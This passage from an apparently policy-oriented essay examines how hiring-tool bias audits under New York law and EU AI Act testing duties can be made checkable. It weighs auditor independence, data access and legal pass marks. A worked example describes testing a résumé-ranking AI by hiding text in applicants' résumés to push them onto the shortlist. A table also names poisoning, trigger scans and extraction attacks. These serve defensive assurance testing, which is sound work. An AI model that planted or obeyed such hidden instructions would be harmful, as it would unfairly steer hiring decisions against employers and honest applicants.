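One way to narrow the gap is to turn each legal requirement into criteria that an auditor can check one by one. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practising auditors, does this for the New York law. Its criteria cover the impact ratios, the employer's governance of the tool and its assessment of the risks. The law explicitly requires only the ratios, but the framework treats the other two as preconditions for calculating them rigorously. An auditor who checks how a company collects and selects its records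 is more likely to notice random scores or an invented split between men and women.

The same approach could work for Article 15. For a tool that ranks résumés, the chain from the legal text to the evidence might look like this:

1. The duty is to resist attempts by outsiders to alter the tool's outputs.
2. The threat is an applicant who hides text in a résumé and can't see the tool's scores.
3. The test adds hidden text to the résumés of unqualified applicants and counts how many reach the shortlist because of it.
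4. The limit is a success rate of 2%, and the tool passes only if the 95% upper limit on the measured rate is below that.
5. The evidence is the tool's version number, the altered résumés, the rankings before and after, and the tester's calculations.

If no attempt succeeded in 150 independent trials, the upper limit would be just under 2% and the tool would pass. Another tester could repeat the whole procedure from the file. But the result would cover only the kinds of hidden text that the tester tried, and the first three steps give no reason to set the pass mark at 2% rather than 1% or 5%.

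The table applies the same reasoning to the main testing duties. It assumes that a competent tester has the necessary access, which is often untrue.

| Duty | Best available test | What a good result shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual bias audit of a hiring tool (New York City) | Impact ratios from the employer's own records | The tool selected the measured groups at similar rates | A pass mark, complete group data |
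| Examine training data for bias (EU, Article 10) | Comparison of groups in the data, with a fresh check of a sample of labels | No large gap in coverage, and no clear sign of unfair labels in the sample | Group data, a definition of "sufficiently representative" |
| Control the risk of discrimination (EU, Article 9) | An equivalence test on real decisions, plus paired tests | Differences in the chosen measure are within the tolerance | An agreed tolerance, enough records for small groups, a link to later harm |
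| Appropriate accuracy (EU, Article 15) | Tests on recent cases from the place of use | The error rate on cases with known outcomes | A pass mark, outcomes for people the system rejected |
| Robustness to errors and changes (EU, Article 15) | Tests on data from other sites and periods, and on realistic faults | The system copes with the changes tried | A list of changes to cover, a pass mark |
| Resistance to manipulated inputs (EU, Article 15) | Standard and adaptive attacks, with proofs for small models | These attacks failed, or no change within a stated limit works | Worst-case assurance beyond that limit, repeatability of adaptive attacks |
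| Resistance to poisoning (EU, Article 15) | Records of where data came from, outlier checks and trigger scans | No sign of the kinds of tampering the checks can detect | Worst-case assurance |
| Confidentiality (EU, Article 15) | Membership inference with reference models, plus extraction attempts | These attacks found little leakage | Worst-case assurance, unless a proof covers the training method |
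| Consistent performance over the lifecycle (EU, Article 15) | Repeated tests and monitoring of live decisions | No large change since the last test | Definitions of "consistent" and "lifecycle", a rule on when to retest |

Bias audits fall short mostly because they lack group data and limits on how much difference between groups is acceptable. Lawmakers and regulators could close many of these gaps by collecting the data safely and setting the limits. The gaps in security testing are harder to close, since for most systems no amount of money or data would produce a test that rules out every attack.

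For nearly every legal duty, test results are only weakly linked to real-world harm. An impact ratio doesn't show whether rejected applicants found other jobs, and an attack success rate doesn't show how many people will try the attack. As Gerchick and colleagues note, job applicants may also face several connected tools and human decision-makers, so an audit of one tool is incomplete even when its numbers are right.

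### Who does the testing

New York requires an outside auditor, and research in other fields suggests that independent auditors do better work than a company's own staff. But the interviews for *Auditing Work* show that the title "auditor" doesn't guarantee a particular role, training or method. The interviewees fell into four groups: those who prepared companies for an audit, carried it out, advised on reducing bias, or certified that an audit had followed a proper method. Their backgrounds included statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. Because there was no recognised standard for such audits, some borrowed from general assurance standards and others wrote their own codes of practice.

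They also disagreed about independence. Some employers had early audits done in-house, arguing that another department was independent enough. One auditor said that working closely with clients improved their data and therefore the audit. Others thought an auditor should give no advice, and two cited the American law on financial audits, which bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Both sides have a point, but an auditor who hopes to sell a company further advice has a reason not to upset it.

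Even a competent and independent auditor may not get the records. The city can regulate local employers, but vendors hold much of the data and usually have no duty under the law. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial" party and had to press it for the data. Non-disclosure agreements blocked other auditors. The guidance included so little on choosing records that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that "would give stellar results", as the same auditor admitted.

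Gerchick and colleagues counted only 11 audit firms, three of which produced more than half of the reports. Demand was also small, with a few dozen reports in 16 months, so it's unclear whether auditors could cope if thousands of employers sought an audit in the same year. There is also some concern about the auditors' competence, because in some published tables the selection rate didn't equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied.

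In the EU, providers of hiring, credit, education and welfare systems will assess their own systems. This solves the access problem, because a provider has the model, the code and usually the test data. But it also means that no independent assessor is there to object when the provider picks a lenient measure. Amsterdam's pilot shows that self-testing can stop a bad system, but a vendor whose sales depend on passing has much less incentive to look for failures than the city did.

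National authorities will therefore have to catch bad assessments, which New York's department did poorly. To measure their own performance cheaply, they could have a second team re-examine a sample of files without knowing the first team's findings, much as the Comptroller did. They could also add a few files with deliberate mistakes, such as random test data or a missing group, and count how many their reviewers notice. Kaur recommends the same kind of check, called a positive control, for red teams.

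### Whether the law should set the limits

Critics of vague standards, such as Napolitano, object that such standards let the company being tested decide what counts as passing. New York's hiring law supports their objection, since it does not require employers to stop using a tool, however low its ratio. With a fixed legal limit, rejected applicants, employers and regulators would at least know what result was unacceptable.

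Defenders of flexible standards answer that no single limit could suit such different uses. British police guidance allows at most one false alert per 1,000 people who pass a face recognition camera. Amsterdam's original welfare model wrongly flagged about 14% of Dutch applicants, 140 times that rate. The police limit would rule out almost any screening of welfare applications, but raising it to 14% would be absurd for a camera in a busy street.

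A fixed limit also gives companies a number to aim at. *Null Compliance* warns that measurements become less reliable near a threshold used for decisions, and employers already have reasons not to disclose ratios below 0.8. If New York banned tools below that figure, employers would have another reason to claim that the law doesn't cover a tool or to select records that raise its ratio. The city also changed its measure for tools that produce scores from the average to the median while writing the rules. The change caused delays and extra work for auditors, and Filippi and colleagues argue that neither version reliably detects bias.

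The defenders are right about a universal limit, but that doesn't justify leaving every choice to the provider. Limits can differ by use, as the police guidance shows, and a regulator who knows how false alarms affect people in one sector can set a limit for that sector. Where nobody can yet justify a specific number, the provider could still be required to publish its own limit and the reasons for it before testing.

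Many of New York's problems were also unrelated to the pass mark. A rule against random test data would work for banks as well as employers, as would rules on which group to use as the comparison, how to report people whose race or sex is unknown, and how to show the margin of error. A regulator could adopt all of these without deciding whether 0.8 is the right pass mark.
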